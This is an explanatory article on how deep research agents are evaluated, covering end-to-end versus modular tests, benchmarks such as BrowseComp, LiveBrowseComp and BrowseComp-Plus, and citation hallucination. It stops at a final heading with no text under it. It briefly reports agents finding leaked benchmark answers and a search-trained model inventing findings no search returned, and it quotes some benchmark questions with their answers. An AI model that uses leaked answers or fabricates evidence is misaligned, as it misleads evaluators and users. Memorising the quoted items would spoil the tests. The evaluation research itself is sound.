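# Testing the Planning and Reasoning of Deep Research Agents Apart from Their Search Tools

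## What a deep research agent does and why it is usually scored as a whole

A deep research agent is a language model that searches repeatedly, reads what it finds, and writes an answer or a report with sources. By mid-2025 OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and xAI all offered one. People use these agents for literature reviews and background briefings, and sometimes to find a single obscure fact.

Most tests of such agents grade only the final output of the complete system. This end-to-end evaluation gives a single grade to the combination of the language model, the search engine, the documents the engine can reach, and the software that connects them. Anyone who wants to know whether the model itself plans well, or reasons well about what it reads, has to separate it from the rest. Modular evaluation does this by measuring one part of the system while the tester fixes, replaces or removes the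 others. Separating the parts is difficult because in a working agent each search result changes what the model looks for next.

### From a request to a cited review

Suppose a city official asks for a literature review on whether planting street trees reduces deaths from heat. The model starts with a plan. *Deep Research*, a survey of the field (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), defines a plan as a sequence of subgoals or tool calls that the model derives from the question and from what it already knows. Here the subgoals might be to find out how much trees cool a street, how deaths rise with temperature, and whether anyone has measured the link between trees and deaths directly. Knowledge from training, usually called parametric knowledge, matters from the start, since a model trained on the main papers can name them before it searches.

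The model then turns its first subgoal into a query and sends it to the retrieval tool, which returns documents. The tool consists of a corpus (the documents it can search) and a retriever (the algorithm that ranks those documents for a query).

The search returns a list of titles and extracts. Suppose most of them are satellite studies, which measure how hot roofs and asphalt get, while research on heat deaths mostly uses air temperature. If the model detects the mismatch, it revises the plan and adds a subgoal for air temperature at street level. It may also reword its later queries after an abstract shows that medical researchers write "canopy cover" where city planners write "street trees". Some of the results will be distractors, documents on the right topic that do not contain the needed evidence, such as a press release about a planting campaign. The model opens the promising papers,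 reads them and searches again. It stops when it has enough evidence or reaches its search budget, the maximum number of searches or turns it may use. Chen, Faria and colleagues report in *DR Tulu 2* that one complete attempt at a question often needs hundreds of searches.

The remaining task is synthesis, which means combining evidence from many sources into one answer or review. The model has to reconcile conflicting studies, determine how much the evidence supports, and cite a supporting source for each statement.

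Planning, in the sense that matters for testing, covers everything in this story about deciding what to look for, in what order, with which queries, and when to stop. Reasoning is drawing conclusions from the question and the evidence at hand. The two run into each other (noticing that surface temperature is the wrong quantity is a piece of reasoning, and its effect is a new plan). Zhang and colleagues use "planning" more narrowly, for the list of subgoals, and treat the writing of queries as a stage of its own, which they formalise roughly as

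queries = M(plan, current subgoal, evidence so far)

where M is the model that generates the queries. The last argument causes most of the trouble. The evidence so far came from the retrieval tool, so from the second query onwards the agent's planning is partly a product of its search engine. Had the first search returned nothing but press releases, the same model would have planned differently, and probably worse.

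### Modules, and a notation for them

An agent's planning or retrieval module may be a separate program or only a function that one model performs. *BrowseMaster* (2025) presents a system with separate programs, in which the language model DeepSeek-R1-0528 acts as planner and another version, DeepSeek-R1, acts as executor. A tester could replace the planner with a different model and leave the executor unchanged. Chen and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a single model issues a query, receives results, and issues another until it arrives at an answer. The same model does the planning, reasoning and synthesis in one running text, so a tester cannot replace the planner separately. The tester can only change what the model receives, for instance by giving it a finished plan or a finished set of documents, and see what it produces.

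Some designs are intermediate. In one set-up in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, a lead agent creates subagents that see only its written instructions, not the original task. The lead and the subagents are all instances of one model, but part of the plan passes between them as a message, which a tester can read, grade or replace with a better one. How cleanly a tester can separate the parts therefore depends on where the design puts a visible boundary.

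A simple notation helps to keep track of what a given test holds still:

score = f(model, retriever, corpus, scaffold, search budget)

The scaffold is the software around the model: its prompts, the interface to its tools, its memory and its limits. It is easy to overlook and can ruin a score by itself. Anthropic reports that in some earlier evaluations the scaffold required the model to put its final report between a pair of tags. At high reasoning effort the models occasionally left the tags out, and complete reports were scored as empty even though nothing had gone wrong with the planning or the search. The questions and the grading method also affect the score, but a fair comparison keeps them constant, so they are not treated as variables here.

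A tester can isolate one part by fixing, replacing or removing the others. If two models run with the same retriever, corpus, scaffold and budget, the difference between their scores is due to the models, at least in that setting. A closed-book test removes the retriever and the corpus, so the model answers without either. A tester can also replace the retrieval tool with oracle documents, which are known to contain the needed evidence, and give them directly to the model, with or without distractors. If someone has listed the evidence documents for a question, the tester can compute evidence recall, the share of those documents that the agent retrieved, without looking at the answer.

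The notation has two weaknesses. First, "model" still combines planning, reasoning, synthesis and parametric knowledge, even when everything else is fixed. A model that scores higher in such a comparison may have written better queries, or it may simply have stored more of the answers in its parameters. Second, f need not be a sum of separate contributions, because modules can interact, meaning that the effect of changing one depends on which others are in place. For example, a model that writes long, precise queries might gain a lot from a retriever that can use them and nothing from one that matches only keywords.

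### BrowseComp and DeepResearch Bench

Two tests show what end-to-end evaluation looks like in practice, one for short answers and one for reports.

BrowseComp, from OpenAI, contains 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, science, history and politics. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), human question-writers made the questions hard to solve but gave them short answers that are easy to verify, and confirmed that the models of the day, including an early version of OpenAI's deep research agent, could not solve them. One published example asks which teams played a football match in the early 1990s, given a Brazilian referee, the distribution of the yellow cards and the timing of a substitution for injury. Checking a proposed match takes minutes, but finding the right one means searching through a great many matches.

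The agent works on the live web, and only its final answer is scored. Some laboratories use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output; Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.7. Because runs are expensive, smaller groups often test on a sample of the questions. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* cuts the test to 120 questions, and *BrowseMaster* reports results on 200. The agent may also find leaked answers on the public web, as Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) notes.

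The leading models now answer about nine in ten BrowseComp questions. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists GPT-6 Astra at 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 87.4%. GPT-4o with browsing scored 1.9% in OpenAI's original BrowseComp paper. OpenAI and Anthropic now have newer models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents a successor as the company's new frontier model. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* uses WANDR for agentic search and does not include BrowseComp.

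It is tempting to read the September list as a ranking of models. But the top three lie within 1.1 percentage points of one another, which is about 14 questions, and a change of scaffold can move the score by more than that. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5 as a team of ten cooperating agents and got 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best result for a single agent. (These runs used a pre-release configuration, so only the difference means much. The team also cost more to run, so scaffold and budget changed together.)

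Larger gaps appear lower in the rankings. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a public leaderboard last updated in May 2026, lists the Chinese model GLM-4.7 at 52.0% in its standard configuration and 67.5% with context management, which is software that controls what stays in the model's working text during a long search. GPT-5.4's scores vary even more. OpenAI reported 82.7%. Parallel, a company that sells search services to developers, ran the same model in its own scaffold with at most 25 search and page-reading calls, and it scored 53% with one version of Parallel's search, compared with 42% and 40% with those of two competitors, Tavily and Exa. Parallel has an obvious interest in that ordering, and the drop from 82.7% probably reflects a mix of scaffold, call budget, retrieval tool and perhaps reasoning setting. Even so, a range this wide makes it hard to treat a BrowseComp score as a property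 of the model. Steel.dev calls such a result "often a system capability signal rather than a pure model number".

Reports are harder to grade, because there is no short answer to compare. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, collected 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English, from specialists with at least five years' experience. An LLM judge first decides how much weight comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability should have for the task, and then writes detailed criteria under each heading. It scores the agent's report and a reference report against those criteria, and the final figure is

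score = agent's points / (agent's points + reference's points)

which the benchmark reports on a scale of 100. A score of 50 therefore means parity with the reference, and 40 means that the agent's report earned two thirds as many points. The detour through a reference has a practical reason: when the judge saw reports one at a time, it tended to give them all high marks.

The results deserve some caution because they depend on particular models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro served as judge, Google's deep research agent wrote the reference reports, and the same agent came first, with 48.9. Du and colleagues compared the judge's scores with those of human experts on 50 of the Chinese tasks and found a strong correlation, which supports the ranking of the agents more than their absolute scores. On DRACO, a similar benchmark from Perplexity, changing the judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points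 while the ranking stays the same, according to Anthropic.

DeepResearch Bench adds a separate check of citations. A judge extracts each statement with the web address that the report gives for it, software fetches the page, and the judge decides whether the page supports the statement. The check produces two measures, citation accuracy (the share of citations that support their statements) and the average number of supported citations per task. Du and colleagues present the check as a measure of retrieval, but it covers only sources cited in the report, so a paper that the agent found and read but did not cite does not count toward either measure.

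### Why evaluators score the whole

The simplest reason to score an agent as a whole is that users rely on its final result. Well-chosen queries do not help an official whose review reaches the wrong conclusion. Du and colleagues based the mix of topics in their benchmark on 96,147 real queries to a chatbot with web search, and they criticise earlier benchmarks for testing browsing and writing in isolation. This argument seems decisive to me for someone choosing between finished products, but it is of little use to an engineer who has to decide what to repair.

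Outsiders also have little choice but to score commercial products as a whole, because the products' steps are mostly hidden and their search is built in. A tester cannot, for example, connect Google's agent to another company's index and run it again. Du and colleagues cite this lack of transparency as the reason the report is the main thing to assess. They also could not confirm whether Google had changed its agent while they were collecting the reference reports. The companies themselves do not face this limit on access, though OpenAI warns that its published evaluations may differ slightly from what ChatGPT produces because the prompts and available tools are different.

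Even a tester with full access has no clear standard to compare an intermediate step with. One agent might begin the street-tree review with existing reviews and follow their reference lists, while another goes city by city through field measurements. Both plans are sound, but a grader with a single reference plan would mark one of them down. BrowseComp's answer key contains the final answer but not the pages that lead to it. This gap matters for its variant BrowseComp-Plus, which *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes as decoupling reasoning from retrieval. So testers fall back on the end result. Zhang and colleagues complain that evaluations of planning often rely on final-answer accuracy, which makes it hard to diagnose a planning failure or compare two strategies.

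The remaining reason for scoring an agent as a whole is that its parts may not have a quality of their own to measure. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. A common design, according to Zhang and colleagues, rewards only a correctly formatted output and a correct final answer. A query therefore earns credit if it led to the right answer with the search tool used in training, and the model may well learn habits that suit that tool. Its planning could then look worse with another search engine even though the model hasn't changed. Modular tests can still be useful, but anyone reporting a result about planning should name the retrieval tool used.

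### Equal scores, opposite failures

Scoring only the whole can hide large differences between agents, as the 2025 DeepResearch Bench results show. Grok Deeper Search scored 40.24 for its reports and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro scored 40.22. Each had about eight supported citations per task, but 84% of Grok's citations were supported, compared with only 39% of Perplexity's. The report scores don't reflect this difference, and the citation check reveals it but doesn't identify the cause. The model may have misread its sources or attached the wrong URLs, or the search tool may have given it too little text.

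Suppose two agents write the review on street trees, and a grader checks each review for ten findings, each from a different paper. Both reviews get six right.

Agent A wrote good queries, but its corpus lacks most medical journals, so it retrieved only six of the ten papers. It reported those six correctly. Agent B retrieved all ten but misreported four of them, presenting the cooling of asphalt as cooling of the air. Both agents score six out of ten, although evidence recall is 60% for A and 100% for B. If a tester gives both agents all ten papers as oracle documents, A's score should rise to ten and B's should stay at six. A developer who saw only the equal scores might buy B a better search engine, which would not improve its score, or give A a stronger model, which would still have no access to the missing journals.

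A third agent, C, has a complete corpus and reports the same six correct findings. It kept searching for "street trees" and never tried "canopy cover", so it missed the same four papers as A. Its evidence recall is also 60%, and it would also score ten with the oracle documents, but its fault is in its planning, while A's is in its corpus. To tell the two apart, a tester has to run A's queries on C's search tool, which would return the four missing papers.

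## Testing the model without search, or with the evidence removed

A closed-book test, such as the instruction-only condition of the benchmark DeR2, requires only a prompt, whereas running one agent's queries on another agent's search tool requires access to both. Because only the model and its prompt remain, the score can be mistaken for a measure of pure reasoning.

Without search, a model can get a question right by remembering the answer, working it out from other facts it remembers, or making a lucky guess from the clues, and the score is the same in each case. Removing search also removes most of the planning. The model can still divide the question into parts, but it has no search results to revise its plan with and no decision to make about when to stop. For example, a model that reviews the street-tree literature from memory can't show whether it would notice that the studies it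 found measured asphalt instead of air.

### Knowledge and reasoning in one score

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, found a way to measure the share of knowledge. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and generated two collections of documents with the same structure. One collection uses real names. In the other, software replaced each name with an invented one of the same type, so that Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent and Toronto became Metrovale. A question about the namesake of the city where a certain actor was born takes the same steps in both worlds, but remembered facts help only in the real one. The difference is the knowledge advantage:

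knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

Without documents, the six models had F1 scores of about 20 out of 100 on the real-name questions and about 0 on the invented ones. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The researchers then gave the models ten documents per question, two to four with the needed facts and the rest distractors. With these documents, the models did at least as well on invented names as on real ones. They could evidently do the reasoning and had failed the invented questions only because they lacked the facts, so a closed-book score of zero is not evidence of weak reasoning.

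Knowledge also helps with planning. In another of their tasks, an agent had to get from one page to another by clicking links, in at most 30 steps. When the agents saw the links but not the text of the pages, they reached the target 20 to 30 percentage points more often in the world with real names. In 48% of steps, GPT-5-mini's written reasoning mentioned something it had not yet seen on any page, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's did so in 60%. One agent on its way to the page for Brussels reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and would probably link to Belgian geography. This plan is sensible, but it depends on remembered geography. Testers can't measure this use of knowledge if they remove the search tool, and even with the tool in place they can't easily subtract the effect of knowledge from the results.

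### How much of BrowseComp models already know

The most thorough use of these tests on search agents is in *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026). Fan, Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether agents really search or mostly use the web to verify what they already suspect. They first gave six models four well-known benchmarks without any tools: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, the academic exam HLE and the assistant test GAIA. Each model had four attempts at every question, and the main measure, pass@4, counts a question as solved if at least one attempt is correct.

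Without search, pass@4 across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored highest at 44.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lowest at 20.4%. Search tools added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek, bringing them to 73.0% and 69.8%. An end-to-end comparison would make these two models look nearly equal, although MiniMax answered more than twice as many questions without search.

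The gain from tools is also an imperfect measure of search skill, because a model that already knows more answers has fewer left to find. With search, MiniMax correctly answered about half of the 55.5% of questions it had failed without tools, and DeepSeek correctly answered 62% of those it had failed. The gap between the two models is much narrower when measured this way, assuming that neither got a question wrong with search that it had answered correctly without tools.

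Pass@4 is also a generous measure. A score of 44.5% could mean an average accuracy per attempt of anywhere from 11.1%, if the model solved each of those questions only once, to 44.5%, if it solved them every time. A model that has narrowed the answer to a few candidates can try several of them in four attempts. Fan and colleagues also told the models to give a best guess when uncertain, which is reasonable for finding the limits of a model's knowledge but raises the share of lucky answers. They switched off extended reasoning for DeepSeek-V4-Pro but ran ByteDance's Seed 2.0 at high reasoning effort, which may have lowered DeepSeek's closed-book score and made its gain from search look larger than it is.

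Scores for other models are very different. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, asked for a single answer without retrieval and found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp, while a group of much smaller open-weight models averaged 1.5%. They treat such answers as leakage, meaning the model absorbed benchmark-specific information in training. Fan and colleagues put more weight on broad knowledge of the world, which can cover questions the model has never seen. A closed-book score can't show which explanation is right. This may not matter much for testing search, since in both cases the agent can start from a likely answer and use the web to confirm it.

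### Search with the evidence deleted

If agents use search mainly for confirmation, they should struggle when confirmation is impossible. Fan and colleagues tested this with the document library of BrowseComp-Plus, where annotators have labelled the documents for each question. They deleted every document that supported the correct answer and left the irrelevant ones, along with "hard negatives" that look relevant but don't help. The agents could still search the remaining documents as usual.

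| Model | Closed-book, pass@4 (%) | Search with evidence deleted, pass@4 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with a useless search tool than with no tool. After fruitless searching, the models mostly failed to keep correct answers that they could produce from memory. Fan and colleagues conclude that irrelevant results lead agents away from correct answers. They call the wider pattern intrinsic knowledge dependence, in which the agent generates a hypothesis from memory, looks for support, and goes wrong when it finds none.

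The drop is striking, but it may have another cause, because the instructions changed along with the tool. In the closed-book test, the models were told to guess, while the default prompt for the search agents told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that suspected the right answer but withheld it for lack of evidence would have been following instructions, yet it would score the same as an agent that fell for a hard negative.

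Changing only the prompt's wording can have an effect this large. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) ran a similar deletion on 557 easier questions answerable from Wikipedia. For each question, they removed the articles that held the answer and any other passage that mentioned it. On the 257 questions that came from real Google searches, Claude Opus 5.5 still gave the right answer from memory 42% of the time and declined to answer less than 1% of the time. The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to answer "unknown" when the results contained no supporting evidence. With the same model, index and questions, correct answers fell to 22% and refusals rose to 21%.

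Their results also show that not every model's score collapses. Opus 5.5 scored 54% on those questions with the articles in place and kept about three quarters of that score when the evidence was removed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 47% to 35%, and the small open model Qwen3-8B fell from 32% to 4%. These questions are much easier to answer from memory than BrowseComp's, so the findings don't contradict the table above. They do suggest that the table's averages should not be applied to stronger models without a new test.

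Other evidence supports the distraction theory. Across the agents that Chandradevan and colleagues tested, 65% of the wrong answers copied a phrase from an irrelevant passage returned by the search tool. An ordinary search tool always returns its best matches, however poor, so a failed search looks much like a successful one. When the tool instead returned a short message that it had found no reliable results, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 91% of the Google questions, up from 15%. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly changed and kept answering from memory. Search-R1, a model trained to search with rewards for exact answers, almost never declined. In 72% of its wrong answers after such messages, its reasoning included a supposed finding that no search had returned.

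When the evidence is blocked from search, an agent's score depends on whether it recognises that the search failed, how much it trusts its memory over the retrieved text, and how willing it is to answer without support. A tester could separate these factors by giving the same answer instructions in both conditions and counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

### Where the queries come from

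Fan and colleagues also traced where the key information in each of the agents' search queries on BrowseComp-Plus first appeared, this time with the evidence available. They classed a query as model-originated if that information appeared first in the model's own reasoning, and as retrieval-originated if it appeared first in a retrieved document. For every model, more than half of the queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. After retrieving a document that supported the answer, agents mentioned the evidence in their reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds in 24.7% of cases for GLM-5.1 and 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, with the other two models in between.

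The figure for queries is less damning than it sounds, because a good planner uses its own ideas to decide what to look for. If a model working on the street-tree review searches for "canopy cover" because it remembers the term from training, the query is model-originated but also improves the search. The measure doesn't distinguish between queries that test a suspected final answer and queries that try a promising place to look. It would help to analyze separately the questions that each model failed closed-book, since its hypotheses on those are less likely to be remembered answers.

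The low use of evidence is harder to excuse, because a better search engine won't help an agent that retrieves the right page and carries on as before. Some of the low use may be an artefact of the three-round window, which is short for agents that can take up to 250 steps. A model may also use a document without mentioning it.

### Questions about the last 90 days

One way to keep memory out of the score is to ask about events after the model's training. The LiveBrowseComp benchmark has 335 questions, each depending on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Fan and colleagues took their starting points from six regularly updated databases, which cover news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes, and filtered out anything famous. One question is to name a film about diaspora whose director also plays the lead. One of the clues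 is that the production company's name refers to a budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. The answer is an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

The answer doesn't have to be new. Another question starts from a vulnerability disclosed in 2026 and asks for the year of a similar one in an email marketing tool, which is 2020. But checkers looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and they rejected a question if every recent page could be replaced. They also rejected any question that one of three people could solve within half an hour.

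Closed-book accuracy on LiveBrowseComp was below 2% for every model, so the filter worked. With search, the 11 models averaged between 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.2% (GPT-5.4) over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Each model scored 14 to 36 points lower on LiveBrowseComp. A separate group of human annotators did about equally well on both, solving 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions they tried and 30% of the BrowseComp ones. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. The agents finished many BrowseComp questions after very few turns, as one would expect if they were checking an answer they already suspected, but far fewer LiveBrowseComp questions ended that quickly.

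The human result is the best part of the design because it makes it unlikely that the new questions are simply harder. They may still be harder for agents for reasons other than memory. Pages about obscure recent events may be scarce in the index the agents used, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one search service. A model's closed-book score also doesn't predict its loss very well. MiniMax M2.5 had almost twice the closed-book score of GLM 5.1 on BrowseComp-Plus, but it lost slightly fewer points on the new benchmark (32, compared with 34).

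The change in rankings is weaker evidence than it first appears, because much of it comes from one model. DeepSeek v3.2 came last of the 11 models on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp, while GLM 5.1 slipped from fourth to seventh. Fan and colleagues report a rank correlation (where 1 means an identical order) of 0.74 between the two benchmarks, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, and infer that positions on older benchmarks partly reflect knowledge. Without DeepSeek v3.2, the published scores of the other ten models give a higher correlation with BrowseComp for LiveBrowseComp (0.92) than for BrowseComp-ZH (0.86). Sampling error on 335 questions can also reach about 2.7 points for a score near 40%, and the top four models are only 3.2 points apart.

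With knowledge removed, the remaining differences in score between models seem to reflect more than search strategy, although Fan and colleagues suggest that strategy alone explains them. All the models shared one scaffold, but they still differed in how well they read long pages, combined evidence and coped with a context limit of 256,000 tokens without software to condense earlier results. Pang and colleagues later ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on LiveBrowseComp in another scaffold with the same commercial search service, and it scored 48.1%, compared with 38.3% in the original study. This 9.8-point difference is almost as large as the 10.3-point range among the open-weight models in the original ranking. The later set-up also allowed subagents and blocked known sources of leaked answers, so it is hard to say which change mattered.

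*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that fresh questions sharply reduce what models can answer from memory. It contains 800 questions in English and Chinese built around information from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46.2% of them with tools and 9.0% without, and people solved 22% within two hours. The closed-book score is higher than on LiveBrowseComp, possibly because the questions mix in older facts as clues. Questions like these also go out of date, since models released later may have learned the facts in training. Wang and colleagues therefore automated the writing of new ones, with some loss of quality. People checked 400 of the questions, and 87.8% passed every test. Questions can also be filtered by something other than date. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a set of 423 questions in 13 languages, had several models attempt the questions without internet access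 to check that they could not rely on recall.

### Literature reviews written from memory

In a closed-book test of literature reviews, an obvious failure to look for is references to papers that don't exist. *Large Language Models for Automated Literature Review* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2024), an early large study, measured how common these were. It collected 1,105 reviews that experts had published in 2023 and gave five models the titles and keywords. In one task, a model had to list ten relevant studies. In another, it also received the abstract and had to write a review of about 1,000 words with ten citations. Software then looked up each reference in the database Semantic Scholar and accepted it as real if the title and at least one other detail matched, or if three other details matched without the title.

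Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 51.6% real references in its lists and 59.1% in its reviews. The rest were invented or too garbled to identify. GPT-4o improved from 21.7% in lists to 50.6% in reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, reached only 4.9% in reviews. Tang and colleagues think writing the text helped the models cite correctly, though the extra information in the abstract may also have helped. The real references tended to be highly cited. Those in Claude's lists averaged between about 650 and 2,000 citations, depending on the field. The software agreed with human checkers on 86 of 100 references, so the percentages are approximate.

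Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, examined how hallucinated citations vary with the prompt. They asked four models for short academic texts on 144 questions under five sets of instructions, and checked the resulting 17,443 citations against two databases. Software labelled each citation as existing, fabricated or unresolved, using a weighted score in which the title counted for 60%. The highest share of existing citations for any model under any instructions was 47.5%, from Claude Sonnet when it was told to write in the style of a survey.

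Restricting the dates reduced the share of citations that exist more than any other single instruction did. When the prompt asked for papers from a particular period, usually a recent one, that share fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. Fewer than 3% of the citations had a year outside the requested period, but most of the cited papers could not be found. This resembles the result on LiveBrowseComp, since memory is weakest for recent material.

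The true rate of invented citations is uncertain because 36% to 61% of the citations in each condition were unresolved. Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were invented, 4 were real, and 15 remained unclear. Both this study and the 2024 study used older models, such as GPT-4o, so their percentages are not a guide to the error rates of current models.

They are even less of a guide to a deep research agent. A model that writes from memory has to reproduce a title, authors and year exactly, whereas an agent can copy them from the document it has just retrieved. An agent's typical errors are to misread the source or to cite it for a statement that it doesn't support. Zhao and colleagues did not check whether the real papers cited supported the claims, and they leave a comparison with retrieval under the same prompts to future work. On DeepResearch Bench, most of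 the citations by Sonar Reasoning Pro, a Perplexity model with built-in web search, failed to support their statements, and a test for invented papers would largely miss this. An agent can still include a reference from memory, but its developers can catch that by comparing the reference list with the record of what it retrieved.

Some of the invented references would be useful to an agent. Zhao and colleagues describe errors in which the invented title closely paraphrases a real one. Such a title is a false citation in a finished review, but an agent that used it as a search query would probably find the real paper.

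## Comparing models on the same search tool and document collection

Testers can change only the model and keep the search tool, scaffold and search budget the same. This setup still tests planning, which a closed-book test removes.

The tester first saves a collection of documents, so that no page changes or vanishes between runs, and indexes it with a single retriever. The tester then writes an interface that sets how many results each search returns, how much of each document the model sees and whether it can open a document in full. Every model gets the same questions, instructions and limits, while software logs its queries and the documents they return.

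The models still read different documents, because each one writes its own queries and responds to its own results. The test therefore measures planning, while any journal missing from the collection is unavailable to every model.

### Building BrowseComp-Plus

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built the best-known test of this kind, *BrowseComp-Plus*, a version of BrowseComp with its own document collection. OpenAI had published only BrowseComp's questions and answers, so the team had to find the web pages that support each answer. They gave OpenAI's model o3 each question and its answer and told it to search the web for evidence, which is much easier than finding the answer from scratch. For each clue in the question, o3 listed a web address and the passage that supports the clue.

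One question asks for the title of a publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom holds a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*, and the evidence is the abstract and two authors' profile pages.

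o3 produced no usable evidence for 124 of the 1,266 questions, and the researchers dropped another 137 because they could not download every page it cited. Fourteen university students checked the remaining 1,005. They marked the passage that supported each clue and decided whether the pages were enough to answer the whole question. If not, they searched the web themselves for at least 20 minutes before giving up. The work took more than 400 hours and left 830 questions. When the students cross-checked samples of each other's labels, they agreed more than 80% of the time. They also found faults in BrowseComp itself, including a question whose writer had confused an author with an actor of the same name.

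The students labelled an average of 6.1 evidence documents per question, including an average of 2.9 "gold" documents, which contain the final answer, though not necessarily word for word. For example, if the answer is that a researcher has seven publications, a page listing all seven counts as gold.

To find distractors, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, then collected up to 100 Google results for each query. After they removed duplicates, the corpus had 100,195 documents averaging 5,179 words.

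An agent sees only a small part of this text. Each search returns five results, and the agent gets the first 512 tokens of each, or roughly 400 words (a token is a word or part of a word). Chen and colleagues set this limit to save money. They found that for 86.5% of the questions, the visible part of at least one gold document still contains the answer. For the other 13.5%, or about 112 questions, a model has to infer the answer from other text or remember it.

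### Results for models and retrievers

Chen and colleagues paired each model with two retrievers. BM25, a long-established formula, ranks documents by the query words they contain. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding retriever, converts queries and documents into lists of numbers and compares those, so it can match texts that use different words for the same thing. The table gives accuracy, evidence recall and the average number of searches per question. Its no-search column comes from the conference version of the paper, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026).

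| Model | No search: accuracy (%) | BM25: accuracy (%) | BM25: recall (%) | BM25: searches | Embedding: accuracy (%) | Embedding: recall (%) | Embedding: searches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 61.7 | 23.2 | 70.1 | 79.0 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 56.6 | 25.9 | 63.5 | 73.2 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 3.1 | 28.7 | 35.5 | 19.5 | 42.9 | 52.6 | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 23.0 | 11.2 | 36.1 | 50.8 | 10.2 |
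| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 10.4 | 35.4 | 36.9 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 22.8 | 7.4 | 28.7 | 35.3 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 10.4 | 7.8 | 0.9 |
| Search-R1-32B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 1.7 |

When every model searches with BM25, accuracy ranges from 3.5% to 55.9%, and the search engine can't account for any of that spread. Much of it comes from the queries. When Chen and colleagues used the full question as a single query, BM25's top 100 results contained 4.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 made about 23 searches of five results each, and those results, at most 116 in total, contained 61.7% of the evidence documents. The ranking formula and document collection were the same and the number of results was similar, but GPT-5 wrote better queries and could adjust them as it read.

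At the other end of the table, Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question, despite instructions to use the tool. It answered 83% of questions correctly when given the evidence documents directly, so its low score comes mostly from failing to search.

Comparing models with similar evidence recall can also show how well they use what they find. With the embedding retriever, Opus 4 and gpt-oss-120B retrieved almost the same share of the evidence (50.8% and 52.6%), but gpt-oss-120B's accuracy was 6.8 percentage points higher. Opus 4 cited 72% of the evidence it retrieved, compared with 56% for gpt-oss-120B, so Opus 4 was apparently better at recognising relevant pages but worse at working out the answer from them.

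Parametric knowledge can still affect scores when models use the same search tool. GPT-5 beat o3 by 6.6 points with both BM25 and the embedding retriever, and by 6.7 points with no search, so its whole lead could come from what it already knew. GPT-5 also retrieved more of the evidence in fewer searches, but remembered answers may have helped it search. Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained both models on BrowseComp questions.

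The ranking can also depend on which retriever the tester fixes. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Opus 4 by 3.5 points with BM25 and lost to it by 7.5 with the embedding retriever. Anyone who had run only one of these tests would have reported a clear winner, so it is worth running at least two retrievers before calling one model the better searcher. (How to divide a gain between model and retriever is a separate problem, which comes up later.)

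### Reasoning effort and reading whole documents

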